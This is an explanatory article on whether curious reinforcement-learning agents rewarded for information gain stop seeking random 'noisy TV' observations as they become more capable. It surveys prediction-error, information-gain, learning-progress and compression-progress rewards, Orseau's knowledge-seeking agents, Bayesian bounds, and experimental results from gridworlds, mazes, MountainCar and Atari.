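# Whether greater capability cures noise-seeking in information-gain agents

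## What does it mean for a curious agent to seek noise?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. A designer usually supplies the reward, such as points in a game or a signal that a robot arm has gripped its object. Since about 1990, some researchers have also given agents an intrinsic reward, informally called curiosity, which the agent computes from its own learning or surprise rather than from success at a task. A well-known problem is that an agent rewarded for surprise earns a lot of reward by watching something it can never predict, such as television static, and may stay there. Noise-seeking is this preference for random observations because they earn high intrinsic reward.

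Researchers use intrinsic rewards because in many tasks the designer's reward is so rare that the agent has nothing to learn from. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) used a nine-room maze from the game Doom in which the agent's only reward was one point for finding a vest. From the farthest room, even a perfect player needs about 350 steps to reach it. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested agents in a similar maze. An agent with only the goal reward never found the goal in any trial, while an agent that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

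The same researchers then trained agents on curiosity alone, without giving them the game score. One version still outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of 48 Atari games. The researchers suspected that game design was part of the reason, since a good game leads its player from one new thing to the next. If so, curiosity could work less well in environments with a less helpful layout.

### Four rewards

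Researchers have defined curiosity as at least four different quantities. In the notation used here, h is everything the agent has observed so far, a is its action, o is the observation that follows, and p denotes the probabilities the agent's model assigns.

Prediction error is how far an observation lies from what the model predicted. A common measure is the surprisal:

prediction error = −log p(o | h, a)

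The reward is larger when the model assigned the observation a lower probability. Burda and colleagues used the squared distance between the predicted and actual outcomes, which equals, up to constants, the surprisal of a model that assumes its errors follow a normal distribution with fixed variance.

Information gain concerns the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent has a hypothesis class, meaning a set of possible worlds to each of which it gives some prior probability. An observation shifts these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of the shift. With θ for a hypothesis:

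information gain = KL( p(θ | h, a, o) ‖ p(θ | h) ) = Σ_θ p(θ | h, a, o) · log [ p(θ | h, a, o) / p(θ | h) ]

The gain is zero if an observation leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged, however improbable that observation was. An information-gain agent can't know the gain before it acts, so it averages the gain over the observations it might receive and picks the action with the highest expected gain.

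Many practical agents keep no probabilities over hypotheses. They have a single model, often a neural network, and training alters it. For such an agent the nearest equivalent is learning progress, the improvement of its predictions over time:

learning progress = (error before the update) − (error after the update)

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) use the logarithm of the mean squared error here. They train a second network to estimate what the old model's error would have been on average, so they don't need to keep the old model.

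Compression progress comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who treats learning as finding shorter descriptions of past experience. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives the example of Newton's law of gravity, a short formula that greatly shortens any record of falling apples. If C(h) is the number of bits that the agent's compressor needs to describe the whole history h, then:

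compression progress = C_old(h) − C_new(h)

Both compressors have to work on the same history. Otherwise a run of easy data would pass for an improvement.

Information gain, learning progress and compression progress overlap a great deal, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, argue that none of them contains the others. Compression progress penalizes the agent for the length of its model, which information gain usually does not, and learning progress depends on which error the designer chose to measure. All three reward a change in the agent, whereas prediction error rewards a mismatch between prediction and observation, which can last forever.

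Herrmann and Schmidhuber also distinguish two ways in which a new object can be compressible. It may have an internal pattern, so that only the object itself gets shorter. Or it may share structure with the system's existing knowledge, so that the two take fewer bits together than apart. They call only the second kind interesting in context.

### The noisy television

Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, received reward in proportion to prediction error. As the model learned from its mistakes in one place, its error there was supposed to shrink, and the reward with it, so the agent would move on. He later called this optimistic, because it assumes that the model will improve wherever its error is high.

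Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, pointed out that in a world with random elements, an agent rewarded for prediction error will concentrate on the parts that are "inherently unpredictable" and keep collecting reward there, even though its model can't be expected to improve. He proposed an early form of learning progress, in which a separate module estimated how reliable the model's predictions were and the agent's reward was the change in that estimate. In a test world of 100 states, with partly random and partly deterministic reactions, the agent's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search. This is decent evidence that rewarding improvement is efficient, but the experiment did not include an agent rewarded for error, so it did not show that such an agent gets stuck on noise.

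Schmidhuber described a screen of white noise in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), but his 1991 paper has no television. In 2008 he contrasted watching the screen with sitting in the dark. The dark is perfectly predictable and the static perfectly unpredictable, and both are boring because neither allows any further compression. Schmidhuber (2010) imagined an agent among coloured boxes, where the red ones hold patterns it can learn and the blue ones hold white noise. The agent only has to learn to open the next unopened red box. Pathak and colleagues credit the white-noise television to this 2010 paper.

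Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. Nobody can predict the position of every leaf, so an agent that tries to predict the raw image stays curious about the leaves indefinitely. Their solution was to predict only the features of the scene that help a network work out which action the agent has just taken. The motion of the leaves gives no clue about the agent's action, so these features should exclude it.

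That leaves noise that the agent sets off itself. Burda and colleagues tested this with a noisy TV, which they described as a "common thought experiment". They put a television in their maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, both for the features that Pathak and colleagues had proposed and for features from a fixed random network. In long runs the agents did sometimes learn to reach the goal consistently, perhaps because they also received a reward for reaching it. Burda and colleagues had seen no such slowdown in their ordinary games, and had to design an environment to produce it.

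A second paper from the same year settled the name. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used "noisy-TV" for any case in which local randomness attracts an agent whose reward is the error of its predictions about what happens next, and remarked that a coin flip would do as well as a television. Later work has kept two versions apart. Either the television is already on, or the agent holds the remote control. Hou and colleagues write both as

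o′ = g(s′, a) + ε

where s′ is the next state of the world, g is the part of the observation that an agent could learn to predict, and ε is noise that has nothing to do with how the world works. As ε grows, it swamps g.

A better model does not stop an agent whose reward is prediction error from seeking noise. Suppose its model assigns every outcome exactly the right probability. Its average surprisal is then the entropy of the outcome, the standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, so the agent does best by seeking the highest entropy it can find. Take a screen of 42 by 42 grey pixels, the image size that the agents of Pathak and colleagues received, and let each pixel take one of 256 shades at random. Every frame gives a reward of 8 bits per pixel, or 14,112 bits, no matter how many frames the agent has already seen.

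### Two kinds of uncertainty

The trouble with prediction error is that it mixes two things. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the true hypothesis. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which hypothesis is true. Information theory gives an exact way to separate them, for an agent with probabilities over a hypothesis class:

H(o | h, a) = E_θ[ H(o | θ, h, a) ] + I(θ ; o | h, a)

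The left side is the total entropy of the agent's prediction. The term E_θ[ H(o | θ, h, a) ] is the aleatoric part, the entropy that each hypothesis would still leave, averaged over the agent's beliefs. The term I(θ ; o | h, a) is the epistemic part, the mutual information between hypothesis and observation. It equals the expected information gain, and *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young et al., 2021) describes epistemic uncertainty in those terms.

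Suppose the agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. It then gives heads a probability of 3/4, and the entropy of its prediction is about 0.81 bits. The toss has one bit of entropy if the coin is fair and none if it is two-headed, so the aleatoric part is 0.5 bits on average. The epistemic part is the remaining 0.31 bits or so.

Tails, with probability 1/4, would prove the coin fair and yield one bit of information gain. Heads would shift the agent's beliefs a little towards the two-headed coin and yield about 0.08 bits. The average, calculated directly this way, is again 0.31 bits. Once the agent has seen tails, the next toss has one bit of entropy, all of it aleatoric. An agent rewarded for prediction error would keep tossing the coin, but an information-gain agent that holds only these two hypotheses would expect to learn nothing more from it.

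For an agent already certain that a screen shows uniform static, all 14,112 bits per frame are aleatoric. An agent that starts out unsure about the screen has something to learn at first, but its expected information gain provably shrinks towards zero under certain conditions. It is more doubtful that a real agent can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, because Mavor-Parker and colleagues called tractably estimating epistemic uncertainty for high-dimensional data an unsolved problem.

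### What "more capable" can mean

Greater capability can mean several things, and they affect an agent's attraction to the noisy television in different ways. In the second of their 2018 papers, Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error, which are too little data, randomness in the thing predicted, a model that lacks the necessary information or is too limited to fit, and a training process that fails to find the best model available. Good curiosity should respond to too little data. Of the other three, randomness is a property of the world, while the last two are shortcomings of the agent. As the earlier paper notes, these shortcomings can leave an agent stuck even where nothing is truly random.

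Better inference means the agent's beliefs come closer to what Bayes' rule prescribes, given the same hypotheses and data. It corrects the training failures in that list.

More computation gives an agent more steps in which to run the same procedures. The decimal digits of π look random, and Schmidhuber notes that no simple statistical learner using a limited window of earlier digits will predict the next one better than chance. Yet a very short program produces all of them. An agent might have that program among its hypotheses and still fail to predict the digits because it lacks the time to run it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber formalize this using the length of the shortest program that produces some data within r steps. This length can only fall or stay the same as r grows, so data that look like noise to an agent with few steps may turn out to have a pattern when it has more.

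A wider hypothesis class lets an agent consider more possible worlds. If all of an agent's hypotheses treat the digits of π as rolls of a loaded die, it can apply Bayes' rule without error and still mistake the digits for random noise. No amount of extra data or time would help it.

Longer planning means that the agent adds up expected reward over more future steps. This lets it cross a dull corridor to reach an interesting room, but doesn't change how well it predicts. The computation needed to find an optimal plan for information gain grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead, and longer planning does not always help. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the agents that Burda and colleagues trained on curiosity alone explored more rooms when later rewards counted for more. When the agents also received the game's score, giving later curiosity rewards more weight hurt exploration.

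The claim that capability cures noise-seeking is about information-gain agents. A capable agent that watches static concludes that the pixels are random, expects that more watching won't change its beliefs, and looks at something else. On this view, the noisy television is a problem for crude rewards and weak learners.

According to the reply, the agent does walk away from the static but may still seek learnable trivia, meaning facts and puzzles that it can learn but that improve its understanding of little else. Examples include the entries of an arbitrary list, the layouts of a series of random mazes, and problems that the agent makes up for itself. Each of these yields real information gain, and there may always be more of them to learn.

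## Why does an ideal Bayesian learner lose interest in noise?

The claim that a capable agent loses interest in noise is strongest when the agent applies Bayes' rule without error and is rewarded for information gain. The example of a single coin shows why.

### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose the agent can toss a coin whose probability of heads, θ, could be any number from 0 to 1, and that it starts with a uniform prior, so every value seems equally likely. On the first toss heads and tails also seem equally likely, and the entropy of the agent's prediction is 1 bit. The aleatoric part, averaged over the prior, is

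∫₀¹ [ −θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ) ] dθ = 1 / (2 ln 2) ≈ 0.721 bits

The remaining 0.279 bits are expected information gain. The change in the agent's beliefs gives the same figure. If the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule turns the flat prior density, 1, into the density 2θ, and the KL divergence between them is

∫₀¹ 2θ log₂(2θ) dθ = 1 − 1 / (2 ln 2) ≈ 0.279 bits

Tails gives the mirror image, so the first toss yields 0.279 bits whichever way it lands.

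Now suppose the agent has seen 100 tosses, 50 of them heads. Its beliefs have narrowed to a peak around one half, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. It still gives heads a probability of 1/2, so the next toss still has an entropy of 1 bit, but nearly all of that bit is now aleatoric. After n tosses that split evenly, the aleatoric part is

(1 / ln 2) · [ 1/(n/2 + 2) + … + 1/(n + 2) ] bits

For n = 100, the sum in brackets runs from 1/52 to 1/102 and comes to 0.6883, which gives 0.993 bits. Subtracting this from 1 bit leaves an expected gain of about 0.007 bits from toss 101.

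| Tosses seen, half of them heads | Entropy of the next toss | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0.279 bits |
| 10 | 1 bit | 0.058 bits |
| 100 | 1 bit | 0.0070 bits |
| 1,000 | 1 bit | 0.0007 bits |

After a large number n of fair coin tosses, the expected information gain from the next toss is roughly 0.72/n bits, and this barely changes if the heads and tails don't split exactly in half. Over a million tosses, an agent rewarded for prediction error would collect about a million bits, while an information-gain agent that starts with a uniform prior over the coin's bias expects about 9.4 bits. If someone puts a new coin next to one the information-gain agent has tossed 100 times, the agent switches, because it expects about 40 times as much information from the new coin's first toss as from another toss of the old one.

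### Two knowledge-seeking agents

Laurent Orseau turned this idea into a general theory of exploring agents, starting from Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Solomonoff induction is Bayesian prediction over all computable hypotheses, with more prior weight on those that a shorter program can describe. Marcus Hutter's AIXI adds actions and a reward signal. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau objected that AIXI needs a "teacher" to define its rewards, and proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world optimally.

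Such an agent has the same form as any planner that maximises future reward. At history h, the value of a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) is

V^π(h) = E^π[ γ_t u_t + γ_{t+1} u_{t+1} + … | h ]

where u is the reward at each step and the weights γ shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. The agent takes the expectation over its own predictions, which average over its hypotheses in proportion to its belief in each. Only u distinguishes one agent from another. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis that implements these agents in software, gives two versions of the 2011 reward:

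Shannon version: u = −log p(o | h, a)

Square version: u = −p(o | h, a)

Both pay the agent for observations it thought improbable. The Shannon version is the surprisal from the previous section, and its expected value is the entropy of the agent's prediction, so the literature calls these agents entropy-seeking. The later agent, KL-KSA (a knowledge-seeking agent named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence), has a different reward:

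u = H(θ | h) − H(θ | h, a, o)

An agent can be rewarded for the fall in the entropy of its beliefs. On a particular observation, this reward can differ from the KL divergence between the agent's new and old beliefs. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads ten times and then tails, the tail makes the agent less certain of the bias. The entropy of its beliefs rises by about 0.65 bits, so the reward is negative, while the KL divergence is about 0.55 bits. The two measures have the same expected value, so an agent that maximises expected reward behaves the same under either.

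In a deterministic world, the Shannon and KL agents assign the same value to every plan because there is no aleatoric uncertainty. Each hypothesis gives every observation a probability of 0 or 1, so an agent can be unsure what it will see only if it is unsure which hypothesis is true. In the decomposition from the previous section, the term E_θ[ H(o | θ, h, a) ] is therefore zero, and the total entropy equals the expected information gain. The Square agent measures spread differently, so its plans can differ, but it also prefers an observation it can't predict to one it can.

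In a stochastic world, the Shannon agent's reward includes the aleatoric term again. Suppose a gridworld hides one object on one of 100 tiles and the agent thinks each tile equally likely. The agent can learn only log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, over its whole life. A tile that shows one of 128 symbols at random gives the Shannon agent a reward of 7 bits at every step. Orseau acknowledged this problem in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), saying that his 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments and "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

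The KL agent ignores that tile for a reason that a short calculation makes plain. By Bayes' rule, p(θ | h, a, o) / p(θ | h) equals p(o | θ, h, a) / p(o | h, a). Putting this into the expected information gain gives

expected information gain = Σ_θ p(θ | h) · KL( p(o | θ, h, a) ‖ p(o | h, a) )

The right-hand side measures how far each hypothesis's prediction lies from the agent's averaged prediction, weighted by the agent's belief in that hypothesis. If every hypothesis the agent still believes predicts uniform static on the screen, every term is zero. The agent's interest therefore depends on differences among its hypotheses' predictions, which soon disappear when it observes pure noise.

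Orseau also expected the new agent not to be a "monomaniac". He thought it would leave a source of information after a while, explore elsewhere and come back later. The coin example suggests why, since the agent gains less from any one source as it samples it, and eventually a less familiar source offers more.

### What the 2013 paper proves

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) define KL-KSA for any countable class of stochastic environments and any prior over it. They focus on the class of all computable stochastic environments, with a prior based on Solomonoff's. They prove that the agent does not treat noise as information, learns the true environment, and avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps.

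The learning result means that the agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. AIXI lacks this property. It learns to predict the consequences of its own policy, but Aslanides recounts a theorem that in some environments it eventually judges that policy good enough and stops exploring, though a better one exists. A knowledge-seeking agent has no conflict between exploring and collecting reward, because it collects reward by exploring.

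An agent's beliefs may never settle on a single hypothesis about the world, even when its predictions are right. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before Tuesday can distinguish this from the hypothesis that emeralds will stay green, and a class of all computable worlds contains endless variants with later dates.

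A trap, in this setting, is a situation in which every later observation is the same whatever the agent does. A KL agent has an incentive to avoid traps because it can learn nothing more inside one. An agent that sought only accurate predictions would have the opposite incentive, since its predictions inside the trap would be perfect. The KL agent has reason to avoid a trap only if its beliefs give it some reason to suspect one.

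All of this rests on assumptions, and the most important one for noise is that the agent gives the true world a nonzero prior probability. Take an agent with only two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads one time in three or two times in three, and give it a fair coin. Each head doubles the odds in favor of the second hypothesis, and each tail halves them. The log of the odds is then a symmetric random walk, which returns to its starting point infinitely often. At each return, the next toss has an expected information gain of about 0.08 bits. In 10,000 tosses the walk returns about 80 times on average, so the expected gains at those points alone add up to more than 6 bits, although the agent began with only 1 bit of uncertainty. The agent never permanently loses interest in the fair coin, even though it applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

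Some results also depend on how far ahead the agent plans. Orseau's optimality proof for the 2011 agent covers only some ways of setting that horizon. Aslanides reports that KL-KSA is asymptotically optimal for its own reward in general environments, meaning roughly that the gap between its value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero over time. He advises caution about such results because an agent already stuck in a trap has no better policy available and so also counts as optimal.

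Nobody can run the ideal agent exactly, because its prior ranges over all computable environments. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that, for finite lifetimes, both the entropy-seeking and the KL agent have limit-computable policies whose value comes within any chosen margin of the best. Limit computable means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, though nobody can tell when the guesses have become accurate. For the exactly optimal policies, Leike and Hutter prove only a weaker bound, one level higher in the standard hierarchy of uncomputable problems.

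KL-KSA with the universal class has perfect inference, unlimited computation and an extremely wide hypothesis class. Its loss of interest in noise supports the claim that this kind of capability removes the attraction of noise. The result does not show how much of that benefit an agent would get from a modest increase in each, and the two-hypothesis agent shows that better inference alone is not enough.

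### Is there a limit to the total?

A Bayesian agent can only learn as much as it did not know at the start. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) expresses this as an identity. If the agent's prior over environments has finite entropy H(θ), the information it expects to gain from its history up to time t is

I(θ ; h_t) = H(θ) − H(θ | h_t)

The last term is an entropy over a countable set and can't be negative, so the expected total never exceeds H(θ). Suppose the agent knows that the coin's bias is one of 101 values, 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, all equally likely. It can't expect to gain more than log₂ 101, about 6.7 bits, however many times it tosses the coin.

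A related bound holds for each possible true world separately. If the true world has prior probability w, the agent's averaged prediction always gives a history at least w times the probability that the true world gives it. Taking logarithms,

−log₂ p(history) ≤ −log₂ p(history | true world) + log₂(1/w)

The left side is the agent's total surprisal, and the first term on the right is the surprisal it would have had if it had known the truth from the start. The difference is at most log₂(1/w), or about 20 bits if the true world had a prior probability of one in a million. In that case, the agent's total surprisal from watching a screen of static can grow without limit, but at most about 20 bits of it come from not knowing the truth. Averaged over the prior, log₂(1/w) is exactly H(θ), which connects the two bounds.

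The bound on the total requires a prior with finite entropy. For a coin with a continuous range of possible biases, the expected total grows without limit, by about half a bit each time the number of tosses doubles. It passes the 6.7-bit limit for the 101-value coin somewhere beyond 20,000 tosses. The gain from each toss still falls towards zero, so an agent can lose interest in every particular source of noise even when there is no limit on what it might learn in total.

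The same issue arises for the universal prior, which gives each program of length K a weight of about 2^−K. Its entropy is infinite because it assigns at least a constant fraction of the probability that any computable distribution assigns, and some computable distributions have infinite entropy. One example is the distribution proportional to 1/(n log² n) over the whole numbers n ≥ 2. Making the weights fall faster, say as 4^−K, gives a finite entropy and restores the bound, but it also strengthens the bias against complicated worlds. Even if the entropy is infinite, the agent's value stays finite if the agent discounts the future or has a finite lifetime, because a single observation chosen from N possibilities has an expected information gain of at most log₂ N bits.

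### Hooked on noise

Aslanides tested these agents in small gridworlds, using a program called AIXIjs that runs in a web browser. In the demonstration "Hooked on noise", he put a noise source on a tile next to the agent's starting position. The tile emits percepts drawn uniformly at random from a set so large that each one is less probable than anything the agent expects to see by exploring. The Shannon and Square agents stopped exploring and watched the tile, while the KL agent ignored it and explored the maze normally. Aslanides shows this result as a chart and doesn't give final scores.

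He does give scores for a related experiment with no deliberately added noise source. The world was a 10 by 10 grid with one dispenser that gave a reward with probability 0.75 at each step, which made it a source of randomness. Each agent ran 50 times for 200 steps, planning six steps ahead by simulating 600 possible futures. The score was the percentage of reachable tiles the agent had visited by the end.

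Aslanides also varied the hypothesis class. In the narrow class, the agent knew the layout of the maze and was uncertain only about which tile held the dispenser. In the wide class, it held separate beliefs about whether each tile was empty, a wall, a dispenser or something else.

| Agent | Narrow class: mean (standard deviation) | Wide class: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 77.2% (20.6) | 98.8% (0.9) |
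| Square | 66.2% (27.4) | 86.9% (7.8) |
| Shannon | 65.9% (29.6) | 72.7% (10.0) |

The KL agent came first in both columns, but for different reasons. With the narrow class, an agent that finds the dispenser has nothing left to learn. The Shannon and Square agents then stay on the dispenser, because its irregular payouts are the only noise in the world. The KL agent values every action at zero and breaks ties at random, so it wanders. Its 11-point lead comes partly from this wandering and is small compared with the variation between runs. With the wide class, finding a dispenser reveals nothing about the other tiles, so the KL agent keeps exploring on purpose.

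In the wide-class comparison, part of the 26-point gap between the KL and Shannon agents may come from the planner rather than from attraction to noise. The planner needs to know the range of possible rewards to work properly, but the Shannon reward has no upper limit, since −log p grows without bound as p approaches zero. Aslanides thinks this is why the Shannon agent did worse than the Square agent, whose reward stays between −1 and 0. The Square agent, 12 points behind the KL agent, is the fairer comparison.

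Another result is a reason for some caution about the software. With the narrow class, the entropy-seeking agents collected more reward than a Bayesian agent built to maximise reward. They stayed at the dispenser for its randomness, which happened to be where the reward was. Aslanides could not explain why the reward-maximising agent did so much worse. He considered a bug in the planner but found this implausible.

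In these experiments the true world was always among the agent's hypotheses, or close to one of them, so they illustrate the theory more than they test it. The KL agent's planning time also grows with the square of the number of hypotheses. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, calculate that a class containing every 6 by 6 grid with two types of tile would have about 70 billion members, too many to hold in memory. For agents that learn from images, Hou and colleagues describe information gain as well founded in theory but computationally demanding and hard to scale. Whether trained neural networks come near the ideal has to be settled by experiment.

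### What the theorem leaves open

The results about KL-KSA concern noise, but the agent's reward does not depend on what its information is about. A bit about the bias of a coin counts as much as a bit about the law of gravity. The agent is also rewarded for reading each entry it has not yet read in a record of past coin tosses, even though the tosses were random. Its reward for learning a coin's bias is the same even if nobody will toss that coin again. The first toss of a new coin gives the agent 0.279 bits, so with an endless supply of new coins it would always have something to learn.

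## Do trained agents ignore noise better as methods and models improve?

An agent that relies on a neural network can't compute its expected information gain exactly, so researchers have tried several substitutes. These differ in how much reward the agent gets from static and how that reward changes as the network improves.

### What each reward gives for static

An agent rewarded for prediction error still earns reward from static even when its model is perfect. If the pixels vary at random around a fixed average, with variance σ², the squared error is about σ² per pixel in every frame. A larger network or more training lowers the error only where there is something to learn, so static supplies a growing share of the available reward. With a perfect model in an otherwise predictable world, static would supply all of the reward, so greater capability makes noise-seeking worse under this reward.

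Random network distillation, from the second 2018 paper by Burda and colleagues, changes what the network has to predict. The method uses two networks. The first, the target, has random weights that never change, and it turns each image into a list of numbers. The second, the predictor, trains on the images the agent has seen and tries to reproduce the target's numbers. The reward for an image x is

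reward = ‖ predictor(x) − target(x) ‖²

The target always gives the same output for the same image, and the designer can choose a target that the predictor is able to match. The remaining prediction error therefore mostly reflects novelty. Burda and colleagues checked this with handwritten digits, training a predictor mainly on zeros plus a varying number of examples of another digit. The predictor's error on new examples of that digit fell as the number it had trained on rose.

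Static can still attract such an agent, because no two frames are the same and each is slightly novel. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) criticises the method because the rate at which this novelty fades depends on how the predictor happens to learn, and so is hard to know in advance. Burda and colleagues considered the objection that a powerful enough learner might copy the target on every possible input, so that the agent would lose interest in static but also in everything else. They answered that ordinary training did not lead to this in the digit experiment.

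Ensemble disagreement comes closer to information gain. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained several networks on the same prediction task and rewarded the agent where their predictions differed:

reward = average over networks k of ‖ prediction_k − mean prediction ‖²

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, explain why disagreement between networks shrinks with experience. The networks start from different weights and see the data in a different order, so they disagree about unfamiliar inputs but converge once they have trained on them. For static, they converge on the average. If each network estimates that average from its own n frames, the estimates vary by about σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the static. After 100 frames, the disagreement is around 1% of σ², while the prediction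 error is still about σ². The information gain from tossing a coin also declines as 1/n. The networks can also agree and all be wrong, in which case the agent loses interest too early.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tried in 2021 to keep prediction error and subtract the part that comes from noise. Their network has two outputs, one for the expected next image and one for the variance of each pixel around it. For a pixel with squared error e and estimated variance v, training minimises

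loss = e / (2v) + (λ/2) · log v

and the agent's reward is the average over pixels of

e − η·v

where the designer chooses λ and η. The network can make the first term of the loss small by raising v, but that makes the second term larger. The minimum lies where v equals the average error divided by λ. With λ and η both set to 1, an agent that has learned the variance of the static earns nothing from it on average.

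The researchers used other settings in some experiments. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders they set η to 2, so by the same calculation each frame of static should reduce the agent's reward by about σ² per pixel. In a gridworld they set λ to 0.1, which makes the estimated variance ten times the error, and set negative rewards to zero. Some of the robustness they measured may therefore come from penalizing noise, which could also penalize transitions that are only hard to learn. They acknowledge that the subtraction may not remove exactly the aleatoric part, and that the variance estimates may be unreliable in the unfamiliar places a curious agent seeks out.

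Still, the method worked much better than plain prediction error when noise was present. In the gridworld, one action scrambled about half the next observation. An agent rewarded for prediction error visited far fewer states when this action was available, while the new agent was almost unaffected. In the two games, an extra action replaced the next screen with photographs. The new agent outperformed random network distillation and inverse-dynamics features (the features that reveal the agent's own last action) when this action was available, but both of those methods outperformed it without noise.

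### Learning progress with two networks

*Beyond Noisy-TVs*, the 2025 paper by Hou and colleagues, introduces a method called learning progress monitoring. One network, the dynamics model, predicts the next image from the current image and action. The other, the error model, predicts how large the dynamics model's errors used to be. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. The agent acts and sees the next image. The algorithm computes ε, the logarithm of the dynamics model's mean squared error on that image.
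2. It puts the transition into a large memory, and puts ε, with the image and action that led to it, into a short queue (100 entries in the maze experiment).
3. The error model looks at the current image and action and estimates the average error that the previous version of the dynamics model would have made there.
4. The agent receives this estimate minus ε as its intrinsic reward. Until the queue is full, the reward is zero.
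5. After every N steps both networks train, the dynamics model on the memory and the error model on the queue. The queue holds errors from before this update, so the error model always lags one version behind.

For static, the old and new dynamics models have the same average error, so the reward scatters around zero. For a transition the model is learning, the new error is lower than the old one, so the reward is positive. Because of the logarithm, the reward depends only on proportional improvement. Halving an error from 0.2 to 0.1 gives a reward of about 0.69, and so does halving it from 0.002 to 0.001.

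Hou and colleagues prove a theorem that links the reward to information gain. They assume that observations have Gaussian noise, independent from step to step and equally strong everywhere, and that the probability of the data depends on the network's parameters θ only through its mean squared error:

log p(data | θ) = −c · log MSE(θ) + constant

For n observations, c is n/2. They also assume that the network after training fits the data at least as well as the agent's updated beliefs do on average, which is true of the best-fitting network. Under these assumptions

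reward ≥ information gain / c

and the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. The second half of that statement needs a further condition, that networks with different errors give the data different probabilities.

Hou and colleagues call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but their theorem gives only a lower bound on the reward, so an agent could earn more from an experience that taught it a little than from one that taught it a lot. The assumption of equal noise everywhere also fits a noisy television poorly, because noise is stronger there than elsewhere. And the theorem averages the old error over many possible networks, while the algorithm averages the errors that one network made on recent data. The researchers say that the case where the Gaussian assumption fails is difficult to analyse, and they rely on experiments instead.

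### The 2025 experiments

The simplest experiment uses pairs of handwritten digits and no agent. An image of a 0 is always followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 is followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. A good reward should fall to zero for both kinds of pair. The learning-progress reward did so after about 150 training steps. The reward from Mavor-Parker and colleagues took about 400 steps, and for a while it was higher for the random pairs, so an agent would have preferred them. EDT, which measures how far a new state is from those the agent remembers from the same episode, gave the random pairs a higher reward throughout training.

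Hou and colleagues then put agents in a 3D maze of three rooms with 2,176 places to visit and no reward except curiosity. They ran each method ten times under three conditions. The first had no noise. In the second, a wall in the middle room showed new random pixels at every step. In the third, the agent saw a random photograph whenever it chose to stand still, so it controlled when the noise appeared.

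EDT visited the most places without noise (1,276), while the learning-progress agent visited the most with the noisy wall (1,434) and with the photographs (1,340). The learning-progress agent averaged 1,348 over the three conditions, about 95 more than the next method. These figures imply that it visited about 1,269 places without noise, nearly as many as EDT but about 165 fewer than it visited with the noisy wall. The method gives no reason to expect more exploration with the noisy wall, so a difference of this size may be partly chance, as may the smaller overall lead of 95.

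The next task was MountainCar, in which a car has to build up momentum to leave a valley. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each agent reached. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that, when set above zero, froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers.

| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
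|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% (± 9.1) | 67.0% (± 14.6) | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% (± 2.0) | 61.0% (± 5.0) | 33.1% |
| Distance from remembered states (EDT) | 82.2% (± 13.6) | 53.5% (± 10.5) | 34.9% |
| Distance between successive states (EME) | 89.2% (± 3.4) | 32.5% (± 11.3) | 63.6% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% (± 14.5) | 28.0% (± 10.1) | 38.5% |
| Error minus estimated variance | 33.0% (± 12.3) | 13.2% (± 4.6) | 60.0% |
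| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% (± 5.1) | 12.8% (± 3.2) | 85.9% |

Learning progress lost the least when noise was added, but it ranked fifth of seven without noise. With noise, it led the ensemble by six points, a small margin given its spread of 14.6 points across only five runs. The collapse of inverse-dynamics features is much clearer. Some of each drop may be unrelated to curiosity, because an agent that set the extra control at random would spend about half its time frozen.

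The last tests used three Atari games, each in a normal version and one where idling brought up a random photograph. The agents also received the game's score as reward. The learning-progress agent scored highest in four of the six cases. Noise lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and raised it by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME scored highest in the normal version of Space Invaders, but its score fell to zero with noise.

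These experiments are good evidence that a reward for improvement resists noise better than a reward for error. They are weaker evidence that the improvement reward beats ensemble disagreement, and it had a drawback in two of the noiseless tests.

### A better objective or a more capable agent?

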